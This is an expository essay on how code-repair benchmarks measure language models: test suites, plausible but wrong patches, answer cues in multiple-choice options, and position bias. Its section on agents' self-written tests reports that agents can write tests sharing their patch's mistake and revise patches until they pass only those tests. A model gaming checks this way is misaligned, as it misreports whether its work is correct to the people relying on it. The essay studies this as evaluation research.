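Before a project accepts a change, another developer usually reads it and comments. *CodeReviewQA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned 900 of these reviews into multiple-choice questions that test separate steps of a repair. In many of the reviews, the reviewer asks for an improvement rather than a bug fix, but the steps are much the same. The reviewer's comment replaces the failing test, so the solver also has to work out what the reviewer wants.

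One of their examples concerns a line that builds a list of Python versions, from 3.7 to 3.10, with a short formula. The reviewer would prefer to see the versions written out, and wonders whether the project could test against 3.11 too. The model gets the code and the comment, and answers three questions:

- **Type:** Does the review ask the author to add lines, delete lines or modify the code? (Modify.)
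- **Place:** Which lines does it concern? (Line 4.)
- **Solution:** Which of four revisions does it ask for? (The one that writes out all five versions.)

Each question after the first includes the correct answers to the earlier ones, so a model that misidentifies the type of bug can still correctly answer the questions about its location and fix.

The reviews come from 199 projects, with 100 reviews for each of nine programming languages. Lin and colleagues kept only 13% of the comments, discarding those that were unclear, that the code's author had ignored, or that already contained the new code.

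The place and solution questions each have an easy and a hard setting. In a place question, each distractor is a different set of lines from the same code, with as many lines as the key. The options overlap as little as possible in the easy setting and as much as possible in the hard one. If the key is lines 4 to 6, an easy distractor might be lines 10 to 12. A hard one might be lines 5 to 7, so the model has to get every line right. The setting makes no difference to a place question when the change affects only one line, because two different lines can't overlap.

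For the solution, Lin and colleagues wanted distractors that resemble the mistakes a model would make. They used another model, Codestral, to find the element of the correct revision with the highest average surprisal, then hid that element and had Codestral fill the gap in many different ways. If the revision were `a % 10 + b % 10 >= 10` and the most surprising element were `>=`, the refills might include `>`, `==` and `<`. They checked by hand that each distractor differed in meaning from the key. The easy setting uses the refills whose internal representations in Codestral are least similar to the key's, and the hard setting uses the most similar ones.

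In principle this is a good way to build questions about behaviour, since the options look alike and differ at a point that is hard to guess from the surrounding code. It fails in the Python versions example, where the distractors replace the `=` that sets the list with `>=`, `<=` or `!=`, so a reader can reject them without looking at the review.

A model has to answer with a single letter, so it can't reason in writing first. It sees each question with the options in every order, 24 times for four options and 6 times for three, and gets credit only if it is right every time. Lin and colleagues tested 72 openly available models, none with more than 72 billion parameters. They also had each model write the revision itself, which they scored by exact match. The table shows five of the models, with all figures in percent.

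| Model | Wrote the exact revision | Type | Place, easy | Place, hard | Solution, easy | Solution, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 30.3 | 77.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 46.6 | 73.9 | 46.7 | 37.3 | 65.5 | 56.2 |
| phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 37.1 | 76.6 | 50.9 | 44.8 | 84.4 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.3 | 68.4 | 74.7 | 69.0 | 84.2 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.7 | 79.8 | 64.2 | 58.3 | 97.1 | 90.9 |

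Each model scores 4 to 10 points lower in the hard setting, except the smallest model on the place question. Larger models are far better at finding the place and choosing the solution, but no better at naming the type of change. This may be because the type question is easy to answer by favoring one option. A model that always chose "modify" would pass every order of the options whenever "modify" was correct.

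The strangest result came from the smallest model, which wrote the exact revision for 30.3% of the reviews but identified where the change belonged for only 1.8%. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that small models write revisions by matching surface patterns. They may be right, but a model that tends to choose a particular letter would also score close to zero under this rule, however well it understood the code. The researchers admitted only models that had done very well on standard multiple-choice benchmarks. They also required each model to give the same answer when the options were reordered, but only clearly more often than chance. A model could meet that requirement and still prefer certain letters, so the 1.8% may reflect both this preference and a weak understanding of the code.

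The larger models' answers are a better guide to whether they can write the revision. Llama-3.1-70B got at least one question wrong 76.5% of the time when it failed to reproduce the developer's revision and 49.0% of the time when it succeeded, so the two abilities are related, but quite loosely. Lin and colleagues suspect that when the model reproduced a revision but couldn't answer the questions, it had sometimes memorised the revision. Some of the revisions counted as failures may also have been good ones written differently. For the smallest model the figures are 99.8% and 99.6%, so its answers can't be used to tell whether it could write the revision.

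### Writing the fix

Early results made repair look much harder than programming from scratch when models have to write the fix themselves. In *OctoPack*, Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) built HumanEvalFix by manually inserting a bug into each of the 164 HumanEval solutions, in six programming languages. Every faulty program still runs but fails at least one test.

The first example is again the function that checks a list for two numbers closer together than a threshold. The bug is a missing `abs`, the command that turns a negative number positive. The function subtracts each number in a pair from the other, so without `abs` one of the two results is always zero or negative, which is below any positive threshold. The buggy function therefore returns true for every list of two or more numbers.

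GPT-4 wrote 86.6% of the Python functions correctly from their descriptions but fixed only 47.0% of the faulty ones. Models often returned the faulty function unchanged or introduced new bugs. Some of the gap between GPT-4's two scores may come from missing information, because the repair task gave it the tests but not the description, and Muennighoff and colleagues regarded repair with the description as easier. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that GPT-4 was reproducing familiar functions without being able to follow an unfamiliar one.

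*OpenHands* (2024) reports results for agents, which are models that work in a loop, using tools to read files, run tests and try again. Its own agent fixed 79.3% of the Python bugs in HumanEvalFix, and another, SWE-agent, fixed 87.7%.

A single average can also hide which kinds of bugs a model fixes. For *DebugBench*, Tian, Ye and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 insert bugs of 18 types into LeetCode solutions, producing 4,253 faulty programs. GPT-4 then fixed 93.6% of the missing colons but only 63.1% of the bugs in which a variable was wrong, and 55.9% of the programs with four bugs at once. Restoring a missing colon requires knowledge of Python's grammar but no understanding of what the program does. Showing the models what happened when the program ran helped them fix syntax errors like this, but not logic errors.

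Three experienced programmers tried 12 bugs of each type and fixed 193 of the 216, or 89%. GPT-4 averaged about 78% with the types weighted equally. The programmers could run the code and took about 20 minutes per bug, while the model took less than ten seconds.

Each of these programs fits on about a page. In *Breakpoint*, Hariharan, Girit and colleagues (2025) moved the task into 30 real Python projects and found ways to make it harder. They generated 930 tasks in two forms. In one, they deleted the body of a function, kept its name and documentation, and told the agent which function to rewrite. In the other, they had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, introduce a subtle bug somewhere in the project. The agent got only the failing tests and had to find the bug itself. An agent normally had 16 chances to search or read the code and 4 chances to submit a fix.

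An agent succeeded only if all the tests passed. In the search form, it also had to change the right function, because it could otherwise have hidden the symptom by changing code elsewhere. This rule is sensible, but it could occasionally reject a legitimate fix in another function.

A deleted function's length and its centrality to the project both predicted how hard it would be to rewrite. Hariharan and colleagues calculated a centrality score from the calls between functions. Each other function adds to the score 1 divided by the number of steps it takes to reach the deleted function. If three functions call it directly and two more reach it through one of those three, the score is 3 × 1 + 2 × ½ = 4.

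An increase of one standard deviation in length cut the odds of success by about 55%, and the same increase in centrality cut them by about 20%. For a task with a 50% chance of success, these increases would lower the chance to about 31% and 44%, respectively. The difficulty therefore came mostly from the function itself, and less from its connections to the rest of the project.

When agents weren't told where the bug was, finding it was a large part of the problem. Once an agent had identified a faulty function, it went on to complete the repair 59% to 92% of the time, depending on the model. Extra submissions helped much less than when the agent knew where to work. Hariharan and colleagues tried four tasks of each form themselves and solved all eight, taking 4 to 30 minutes on each. They generally found the single hidden bugs easier than the deleted functions.

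Success rates ranged from 55% on the easiest tasks to 0% for o4-mini on projects with four related functions damaged at once, even with double the usual number of steps and submissions. That model dates from early 2025, so the agents of late 2026 may not have the same limit. The method will probably stay useful after these scores are out of date, because testers can always damage more functions or choose more central ones. It can't rule out recall, though, because all of the projects are popular and public, and a model may have seen the undamaged code in training.

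### Why passing the tests is not enough

Almost all of these scores depend on test suites, which can miss bugs on untested inputs. A plausible patch is a fix that passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose the tests for `carries` are 15 + 25 and 18 + 17, which both involve a carry, and 12 + 13, which doesn't. The faulty version fails the first test. The table shows the results of three possible patches on these tests and on a fourth sum that the test suite leaves out.

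| Condition | 15 + 25 | 18 + 17 | 12 + 13 | 14 + 13 (not tested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty: `> 10` | no (wrong) | yes | no | no |
| Patch 1: `>= 10` | yes | yes | no | no |
| Patch 2: `> 9` | yes | yes | no | no |
| Patch 3: `> 5` | yes | yes | no | yes (wrong) |

All three patches are plausible, but `> 5` is wrong. The patch `> 9` is correct although it differs from the contestant's `>= 10`, so comparing the text of the two fixes would not have solved the problem either. The review *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) cites a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed from the developers' own fixes.

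Wrong patches can outnumber correct ones. One collection in the review contains 1,988 plausible patches from PraPR, an older repair tool that doesn't use a language model, and only 83 are correct. The proportion of correct patches depends heavily on the programs and their tests. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, 125 of DeepSeek-Coder's 127 plausible fixes for Java versions of the student assignments were correct, compared with 6 of 27 for the C and C++ projects.

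Coding agents complicate this because they often write some of the tests. By late 2026 an agent can take a bug report, search the project, write a test that reproduces the problem, edit several files, and keep revising until the tests pass. If it misinterprets the report, its test may contain the same mistake as its patch. For example, an agent that treats a carry as needing a total above 10 could write a test saying that 15 + 25 has no carry, and the faulty program would pass that test.

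In an experiment by Wu and colleagues with 449 tasks, 50 of the 229 patches based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed model-generated tests failed the hidden tests (21.8%). For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 failed (33.0%). The researchers then had the models revise their patches using the generated tests. With Claude, the number of patches that passed both sets of tests rose from 179 to 187, but the number that passed only the generated tests rose more, from 50 to 64.

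Hidden tests written by developers are better, but they also miss some wrong patches. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects. The agent gets a description of each problem, and hidden tests check its patch. One group took 877 patches that had passed and ran all the developers' available tests, including those the benchmark normally leaves out. This exposed 68 wrong patches, or about 8%. Another group wrote stronger tests and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed. Of those, 2,184 failed, or about 20%.

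These percentages suggest that agents' scores on this benchmark overstate how many problems they have solved. They don't give a single error rate for agents, because they come from different collections of patches and different standards of proof. Agents now produce large numbers of patches that pass the tests, so judging their repairs depends largely on how good the tests are.

Stronger tests can also be unfair. Before running the 11,041 patches, the second group found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 problems required some peculiarity of the original fix, and it had to revise or remove those tests. OpenAI examined 138 of the problems, chosen because models had solved them inconsistently, and found that some of the benchmark's own tests required things the problem description never mentioned, so an agent could fail those tests with a good repair.

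Sometimes researchers cannot tell whether a patch is correct. The researchers who studied the 877 patches also compared each one with the developers' fix on newly generated inputs, and 260 behaved differently. They examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because it was unclear what the program was supposed to do.

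## How the options can give away the answer

With a multiple-choice question, testers never have to judge an unfamiliar patch, because they choose the correct and incorrect options in advance. But the model may be able to pick the correct option by comparing it with the others, without reading the program or knowing what it should do.

A tester can measure how much the options give away by showing the model only the options and asking it to choose. The model's accuracy on this version is called the choices-only baseline. If it is well above chance, which is 25% for four options, something in the options distinguishes the correct answer from the others.

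### Running the baseline on code

The tester can remove the specification, the surrounding code or both, which gives four versions of the question.

| What the model sees | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|
| Specification, code and options | This is the ordinary score |
| Code and options | The code is enough to work out what the program is for |
| Specification and options | The blank hardly depends on the rest of the program |
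| Options only | The options reveal the key |

The function `largest` shows why the two middle versions are worth running. Suppose the tester gives the model only the specification, which asks for the largest number in a list, and the options `n > best`, `n < best`, `n == best` and `n > numbers[0]`. Most programmers would choose `n > best` without seeing the loop. Giving the model the code without the specification hides very little, because the function is still named `largest`, so the tester has to rename the function as well.

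A question may be sound even if a model scores high on it without the specification. The Yale programmers of 1982 had no specification either, and most worked out from the other lines that `Read(N)` was missing. A high score without the code is more worrying, because the model may just be matching the description to a likely-looking line.

The options can also contain the code that the tester is trying to hide. In Lin and colleagues' printed example from CodeReviewQA, each proposed revision appears below the old line it would replace. If a tester deleted the submitted code from the prompt, that line would still appear four times, once in each option.

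The tester should shuffle the options so that a model can't beat 25% by always choosing the letter that is most often correct. Telling a weak cue from luck also takes a fair number of questions. On CodeMMLU's 76 repair questions, a guesser would average 19 correct answers, and a score of 25 would not be strong evidence that a model did more than guess.

### Evidence from other subjects

Apparently no one has published how accurately models answer code-repair questions when shown only the options, for CodeMMLU, CodeReviewQA or any other benchmark. The evidence that options can give away the answer comes from questions about science, general knowledge and everyday situations.

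The first results for large language models are dated, but later results have followed the same pattern. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) gave four openly available models only the options from three benchmarks, along with 5 to 25 solved examples in the same form. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models scored significantly higher than they would have by always choosing the most common letter. The highest score was 58.5%, by Meta's LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description.

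Memorised answers did not seem to explain this. Balepur and colleagues showed models the question but either put the correct answer in all four places or left the options blank, so only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models beat the baseline only once, and only slightly. In another test, the models judged each option separately as true or false. Most did worse than when they saw the options together, so they were probably comparing the options and not just reacting to suspicious words in one of them.

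Two later studies measured this in different ways. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replaced every word of the question with a meaningless marker and tested three models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on questions it had not seen. The table gives both sets of results as percentages.

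| Benchmark | Chance | Small models, question shown | Small models, question hidden | Model trained on options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 25 | 83.4 | 26.7 | – |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 25 | 60.2 | 32.5 | 39 |
| ARC (school science) | 25 | 91.4 | 40.5 | – |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 73.3 | 58.0 | 87 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 10 | – | – | 41 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 10 | – | – | 34 |

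How much the options give away depends on the benchmark. Hiding the question lowered the small models' scores almost to chance on CommonsenseQA, but by only 15 points on HellaSwag.

The trained model scored higher because it had practised on each benchmark and could learn the habits of the people who wrote it. On the options from MMLU-Pro, the same model scored 23% before this training and 41% afterwards. The 41% score is a better measure of how much information the options contain, though it is a minimum, because another method might find more. But it overstates what a model without such practice would get from them.

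None of these figures measures how much a model relies on the options when it can also see the question. A model that scores 73% with the question and 58% without it did not necessarily answer most of the questions by exploiting cues, because it may have understood the same questions it could have guessed from the options alone.

### Guessing the question from the options

A model can also find the correct answer by inferring the question from the options. This takes knowledge of the subject, so it is a much less serious flaw in the test than a correct answer that happens to be the longest option.

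In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested how well 12 models could answer questions from the options alone. Most of the models could reason in writing before answering. Across three benchmarks, reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the full question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 55.7% on the ARC benchmark from the options alone. Letting a smaller version of GPT-5 reason for longer made little difference to its options-only score.

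The researchers then read 180 pieces of this reasoning about ARC. Sometimes the model used a superficial cue, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often it recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. When it guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it chose the correct answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Written reasoning isn't a reliable record of how a model reaches its answer, but these explanations passed several checks. For example, another model could usually predict the chosen option from them.

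In one ARC question about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, which was the correct answer, but it did so because the engine was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle. Edits like this can show whether a model is using a particular cue, and a tester could make them to code options too.

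*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) automatically checks whether models find the correct answer through a shortcut or by inferring the question. Given only the options, three strong models try to pick the correct answer and guess the question. If they pick correctly but their guessed question differs in meaning from the real one, the check counts the question as having a shortcut. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, counting this way reduced the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%.

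The 6% figure is rough because the model that compares the guessed and real questions agreed with human judges 82% of the time, but the difference is still too large to ignore. In the same audit of 12 benchmarks, ten models were about equally accurate on questions with and without shortcuts, and removing the questions with shortcuts did not change the models' ranking. Balepur and colleagues did not audit any coding benchmarks.

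The distinction matters even more for code, because an option can be a whole function. In CodeMMLU's completion questions, a model given only the four options still sees four attempts at the same program. For the question about numbers closer together than a threshold, it could infer the program's purpose from what the functions have in common, then detect that one compares only neighbouring numbers. Doing so requires reading code and finding a bug, which is much of what the test is meant to measure.

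A choices-only score on such questions is therefore hard to interpret without checking how the model chose its answers. The tester could ask the model what the correct function should return for a few inputs. A model that has worked out the specification should be able to answer, while one that chose the tidiest option probably couldn't. Short options such as `n > best` give the model much less information, so a high score is more likely to come from superficial cues.

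### Cues in the code itself

An option's source can give away the answer, so it is the first thing to check. In CodeMMLU's fill-in questions, the correct answer comes from the original solution and a language model wrote the distractors. HellaSwag also combines human-written answers with model-written distractors, and it had the highest choices-only score in the 2024 experiments. MMLU-Pro also fits this pattern. It used GPT-4 Turbo to extend MMLU's four options to ten, and the trained model's lead over chance grew from 14 points to 31.

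The options can still give away the answer when one author writes them all. Chandak and colleagues also tested an imitation of MMLU in which a model had written the questions and all the options, and their trained model identified the correct answer to 61% of the questions. A person or model may write the true answer differently from the false ones. CodeMMLU's distractors are small edits to the correct answer, which should limit differences in style but creates another problem, described below.

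A second cue is how ordinary the code looks. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) examined about 8,300 bug fixes from ten Java projects and found that buggy code tends to have higher surprisal than other code. Checking the lines with the highest surprisal first was about as efficient at finding bugs as using some well-known bug-finding programs. If distractors resemble real bugs, the option with the lowest surprisal should be the key more often than chance.

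That last step is an extrapolation, because the study looked at lines in real projects, not lists of options. A tester can check it by having a language model calculate each option's surprisal without the question, then always choosing the option with the lowest. Averaging the surprisal per token is best, since a long option would otherwise look surprising just because it has more text. For the 1983 averaging program, this method would probably choose `Count := 0` over `Count := -1` in both versions, which would be right for the ordinary version and wrong for the odd one.

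Questions about facts show a similar effect. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, estimated how much of Wikipedia's text relates to each option in sets of biology, pharmacology and general science questions. Ignoring the question and always choosing the option with the most coverage scored up to 9 percentage points above chance. Wrong options written by language models often showed much the same pattern as those written by human experts.

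The correct answer can also stand out as the strangest option. Lin and colleagues made the wrong options for CodeReviewQA by replacing the most surprising element of the correct answer with a model's alternatives, which may be more ordinary than the original. A trained model could learn to choose the strangest option as easily as the most ordinary one, so the tester should check for both cues.

Some distractors are impossible to run, whatever the program is for. Suppose the blank in `largest` is its first line, and the options are:

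- `best = numbers[0]`
- `best = numbers`
- `best = number[0]`
- `best = 0`

The second option sets `best` to the whole list, so the program stops with an error when it tries to compare a number with a list. The third uses `number`, which doesn't exist. An automatic code checker could detect both faults without knowing that the function should find the largest number. That leaves two options. If such checks leave only the correct answer and one wrong option in every question, the proper baseline for guessing is 50%, not 25%.

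An experiment by Song and Park shows how much unsuitable distractors can raise accuracy. They kept the questions and correct answers but replaced the distractors with city names. Accuracy rose to between 98.5% and 99.7% on all four benchmarks, including MMLU, where it had been 60.2%. A line of code with an undefined name is less out of place than a city name, but it also makes a question easier because it can be ruled out without working out the answer.

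The last cues are length, comments and style. The key may be longer because it handles a case that the distractors leave out, or it may be the only option with a comment from the original programmer. Even a difference in spacing or quotation marks could identify it. Testers can remove comments and run an automatic formatter on every option, neither of which normally changes a program's behaviour. Length is harder to equalise because a correct program sometimes needs an extra line. The effect of these cues on scores for code is unknown.

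### Finding the key by majority vote

If a tester makes each distractor by copying the key and changing one thing, the key will have more in common with the distractors than they have with one another. The options for `largest` have this flaw, which becomes visible when each option is split into two features.

| Option | Comparison | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| `n > best` | `>` | `best` |
| `n < best` | `<` | `best` |
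| `n == best` | `==` | `best` |
| `n > numbers[0]` | `>` | `numbers[0]` |
| Most common value | `>` | `best` |

Someone who had never seen a computer program could find the correct answer, `n > best`, by taking the most common value in each column.

The vote is even clearer if three distractors each change a different feature, because the key's value then wins every column by three to one. If two distractors change the same feature in different ways, the key's value still wins that column, with two votes against one for each alternative. The vote is tied only if all three distractors change the same feature, each in a different way. CodeMMLU's questions are at risk of giving away the answer like this, although nobody seems to have measured how often the vote succeeds.

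Test designers have known about this cue for decades. *Convergence principles*, a 1981 study, proposed that the options in some intelligence tests contain enough information to identify the correct answer. It set out three formal rules for deducing the answer, applied them to two tests and reported an experiment that supported the idea. Balepur and colleagues included a rule against such cues among the 19 writing rules in their 2026 audit of 12 benchmarks, and only TruthfulQA broke this one often.

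Question 8, the inversion-counting question, avoids the problem by combining two starting points with two stopping points.

| | Stops at the end of the array | Stops one place early |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0 | Option a | Option b |
| Starts just after `i` | Option c (key) | Option d |

Each starting point and each stopping point appears in two options, so counting features gives no reason to prefer c.

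A tied vote removes the superficial cue, but an experienced programmer might still guess the answer by inferring the question and recalling the usual code. The expression `j=i+1` suggests a loop inside another loop, which programmers often use to compare every pair of items in an array. The inner loop usually runs to the end of the array, as it does in option c.

The Python versions question in CodeReviewQA has a different weakness. Only the correct option sets the list, because it uses `=`. All four options use different operators, so picking the most common operator would not reveal the answer.

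The key is even easier to spot because the old line shown above each revision also uses `=`. Grouping the operators by type before voting would give the wrong answer, since three of the four are comparisons. The key stands out here because it differs from the other options, unlike the key in `largest`, which stands out because it is typical of them.

One example doesn't show how many of the other questions have this weakness. But Qwen2.5-72B's score of 97.1% on the easy version of this task would be more informative with a choices-only baseline for comparison.

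### Students who eliminate options

Students also use the options to avoid some of the work. McCartney, Moström and colleagues (2004), in *Questions, Annotations, and Institutions*, examined students' marks on 56 papers from the twelve-question test containing Question 8. They distinguished tracing variables through the code from elimination, which they identified by crossed-out options or changed answers.

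| What the student wrote | Correct on missing-code questions | Correct on questions about a program's result |
|---|---|---|
| A trace of the variables | 11 of 17 (65%) | 180 of 238 (76%) |
| Signs of elimination | 36 of 59 (61%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |
| Other marks | 22 of 40 (55%) | 20 of 37 (54%) |
| Nothing | 82 of 164 (50%) | 46 of 92 (50%) |

Students traced the code in 61% of the questions about a program's result but in only 6% of the missing-code questions. They used elimination in 6% of the result questions and 21% of the missing-code questions. One likely reason is the effort of fully tracing a missing-code question, which requires working through the program once for every option. McCartney and colleagues suggest that many students instead form an idea of how the program should work, then look for an extreme case that rules some options out.

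The paper describes elimination as slightly more effective than tracing on the missing-code questions, but by its own counts tracing did slightly better, at 65% correct against 61%. With only 17 traced answers, that difference is too small to be meaningful, and the better students may again have preferred tracing.

Eliminating options can involve understanding the code. A student who tries the array 1, 2, 3 on Question 8 can reject options a and b because they report an inversion where there is none. That student has efficiently worked out part of the program's behaviour. Another student might cross out the same two options because `j=0` looks too simple, and would leave identical marks on the paper.

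### Writing better options

The simplest remedy is to balance the features, as Question 8 does. For `largest`, the tester could replace `n == best` with `n < numbers[0]`. Each comparison operator and each value compared with `n` would then appear in two options. The new distractor would still be wrong, since it returns 3 instead of 9 for the list 3, 9, 5.

However, balancing the options can produce a second correct answer. In the function that checks whether adding two last digits involves a carry, the correct answer is `>= 10`. Combining two operators with two numbers gives `>= 10`, `> 10`, `>= 9` and `> 9`. Each operator and each number appears twice, but `> 9` is also correct, because the digits always add up to a whole number. The tester has to run every combination before using it, and some blanks won't have four suitable options.

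Another approach is to make the key sound like the distractors. *SWE-QA* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) did this for 9,072 multiple-choice questions about 12 Python projects. The options are written explanations of how parts of a project work together, not lines of code. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B, wrote each question and its key, wrote three distractors, and then reworded the key to match their style.

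The rewording should remove obvious differences in tone, but it can't remove differences in content. The distractors may still share most of their claims with the key, because the model saw the key when it wrote them. Elkoussy and Perez don't report a choices-only baseline, so it is unclear how well the rewording worked.

Llama-3.2-3B's score suggests that something else may be giving away answers. It scored about 66%, while DeepSeek-R1, which has around 200 times as many parameters, scored 61%. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that differences in the models' design may be responsible. But Llama-3.2-3B also wrote the questions and the answers. Its score may be higher because the correct options match its own phrasing, or because it repeats mistakes that it made when writing the keys. The researchers corrected 66 keys that didn't match the answers of nearly all the larger models, but this method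 wouldn't catch a mistake that several models shared. Running the choices-only baseline on Llama-3.2-3B would help to separate these explanations.

Testers can also use a model to find and remove questions that are too easy to guess, which is known as adversarial filtering. This removes only the cues that the filtering model uses. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up selection of HellaSwag questions, and models that see only the options, without being trained on them, do worse on it than on the original. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the options, it found 93% of the correct answers in GoldenSwag and 87% in HellaSwag. The filtering seems to have removed some cues and left others, perhaps in a more consistent form. Filtering can also discard good questions if the model answered them by correctly inferring what they asked.

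Using a language model to add or rewrite options can introduce new errors. One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes, and the correct answer is "zero". A model added the distractor "does not change", which means the same thing. In the 2026 audit, the share of questions with an apparently correct distractor rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. When Balepur and colleagues asked three models to repair the writing errors in TruthfulQA, more than half of the rewritten questions contained a new error. For questions about code, a test suite can catch many distractors that are accidentally correct.

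A more drastic solution is to remove the options. Chandak and colleagues had models answer freely, then had a second model check whether each answer matched the reference answer. On difficult mathematics problems, they compared this method and multiple choice with the correct grading, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A small matching model scored 0.97, while multiple choice scored 0.26. Most of the errors in multiple choice came from giving credit to models that couldn't produce the answer without the options.

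For code, running the free answer on a test suite usually makes more sense than matching it to a reference. To match it, the second model would have to recognise that `> 9` and `>= 10` do the same thing here, and with longer programs, recognising such equivalences can be harder than the original question. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that for some problems, checking an answer directly is easier than comparing it with a reference.

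The most effective way to protect a multiple-choice test is to use the same options twice, with a different correct answer each time. Balepur and colleagues recommended this kind of pairing in 2024. For example, a tester could ask for the largest number in one version and the smallest in the other, which changes the correct answer from `n > best` to `n < best`. If the tester gives credit only when both answers are correct, as in *Delulu*, a model that always picks the same answer from the same options scores zero, however many cues the options contain.

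In that example, though, a model could still match "largest" to `>` without reading the loop. A better test keeps the specification the same and changes the code. The two averaging programs of 1983 do this, and `Count := 0` and `Count := -1` could be the options for both. To choose correctly both times, the reader has to notice what each program does with `Sum`.

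## Option order, answer format and small samples

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question can change when the correct option moves from B to A, even if the question is otherwise the same. Position bias is a tendency to choose an option for its letter or place in the list, regardless of its content. To measure it, a tester runs a set of questions four times, with the correct option at A in every question, then at B, C and D, and compares the scores. A model that always answered B would score 100% in the second run and zero in the other three, an average of 25%.

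### The same questions in four orders

Nguyen Manh and colleagues tried this with 17 models on CodeMMLU's completion questions, in which the model chooses the whole body of a short function. The table gives the scores of six models in percent. These scores are consistent with a set of 164 questions, although the benchmark lists 163.

| Model | Key at A | Key at B | Key at C | Key at D | Average |
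|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 0.0 | 90.2 | 14.0 | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | 3.7 | 1.2 | 93.9 | 15.9 | 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 1.2 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 56.1 | 53.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 56.1 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 76.8 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o | 80.5 | 78.1 | 71.3 | 70.1 | 75.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79.3 | 77.4 | 82.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 |

CodeLlama-7B-Python, an older model from Meta, apparently chose B nearly every time. It scored 90.2% when B was correct, but its average across positions was about what blind guessing gives. The version trained to follow instructions had the same bias toward C. DeepSeek-Coder 33B almost never chose A when A was correct, yet it averaged 53.7%, far above guessing, which shows that a strong position bias can hide real ability.

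The share of questions a model answers correctly in all four positions can't exceed its score in its worst position. That limit is 70.1% for GPT-4o and zero for CodeLlama-7B-Python.

The true share could be much lower than the cap. GPT-4o gave 164 wrong answers over the four runs, the same as the number of questions. If it had missed each question exactly once, it would have answered none of them correctly in all four positions. That is very unlikely, but only question-by-question results could rule it out.

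Some of GPT-4o's ten-point gap may also be luck. If the four runs were independent, a model with no bias would show differences this large about 8% of the time. But the runs used the same questions, so the real chance is probably smaller.

### Newer models

All of these models are old. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 questions on academic subjects. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst position, in percentage points. In the last column, the prompt included "Let's think step by step".

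| Model | Answering directly | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The bias has shrunk but not gone away. With this many questions, even GPT-5.2's 3.6-point gap is too large to be luck. The gap depends on the prompt and the language of the questions. When the prompt began with five solved examples, Qwen3-1.7B's gap grew to 56.9 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's to 10.1, perhaps because certain letters were the answer more often in the examples. On Chinese versions of the questions, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points even with step-by-step prompting.

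Li and colleagues say that models that reason at length before answering are almost immune to this bias, but they tested only two such models, both from DeepSeek, on multiple-choice questions. Nobody appears to have repeated the CodeMMLU experiment with 2026 models, so the size of the bias on code in these models is unknown. A recent leading model's score is unlikely to shift by 90 points, but a shift of a few points would be enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

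### Where the preference comes from

In multiple-choice tests, a model can favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), by Chujie Zheng and colleagues, separated the two effects and found that the letter was the main cause of bias. Models give some letters a higher probability than others, independently of what the options contain. Preferences for a place in the list were weaker and less regular, and varied with the model and the task.

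Models favour different answer positions. *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models tended to choose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku tended to choose the last. This fits CodeMMLU's results for GPT-4o, which scored highest when the correct answer was A, and for Claude 3 Haiku, which scored lowest when it was A. It doesn't fit the results for the CodeLlama models, which are built on Llama but rarely chose A when it was correct.

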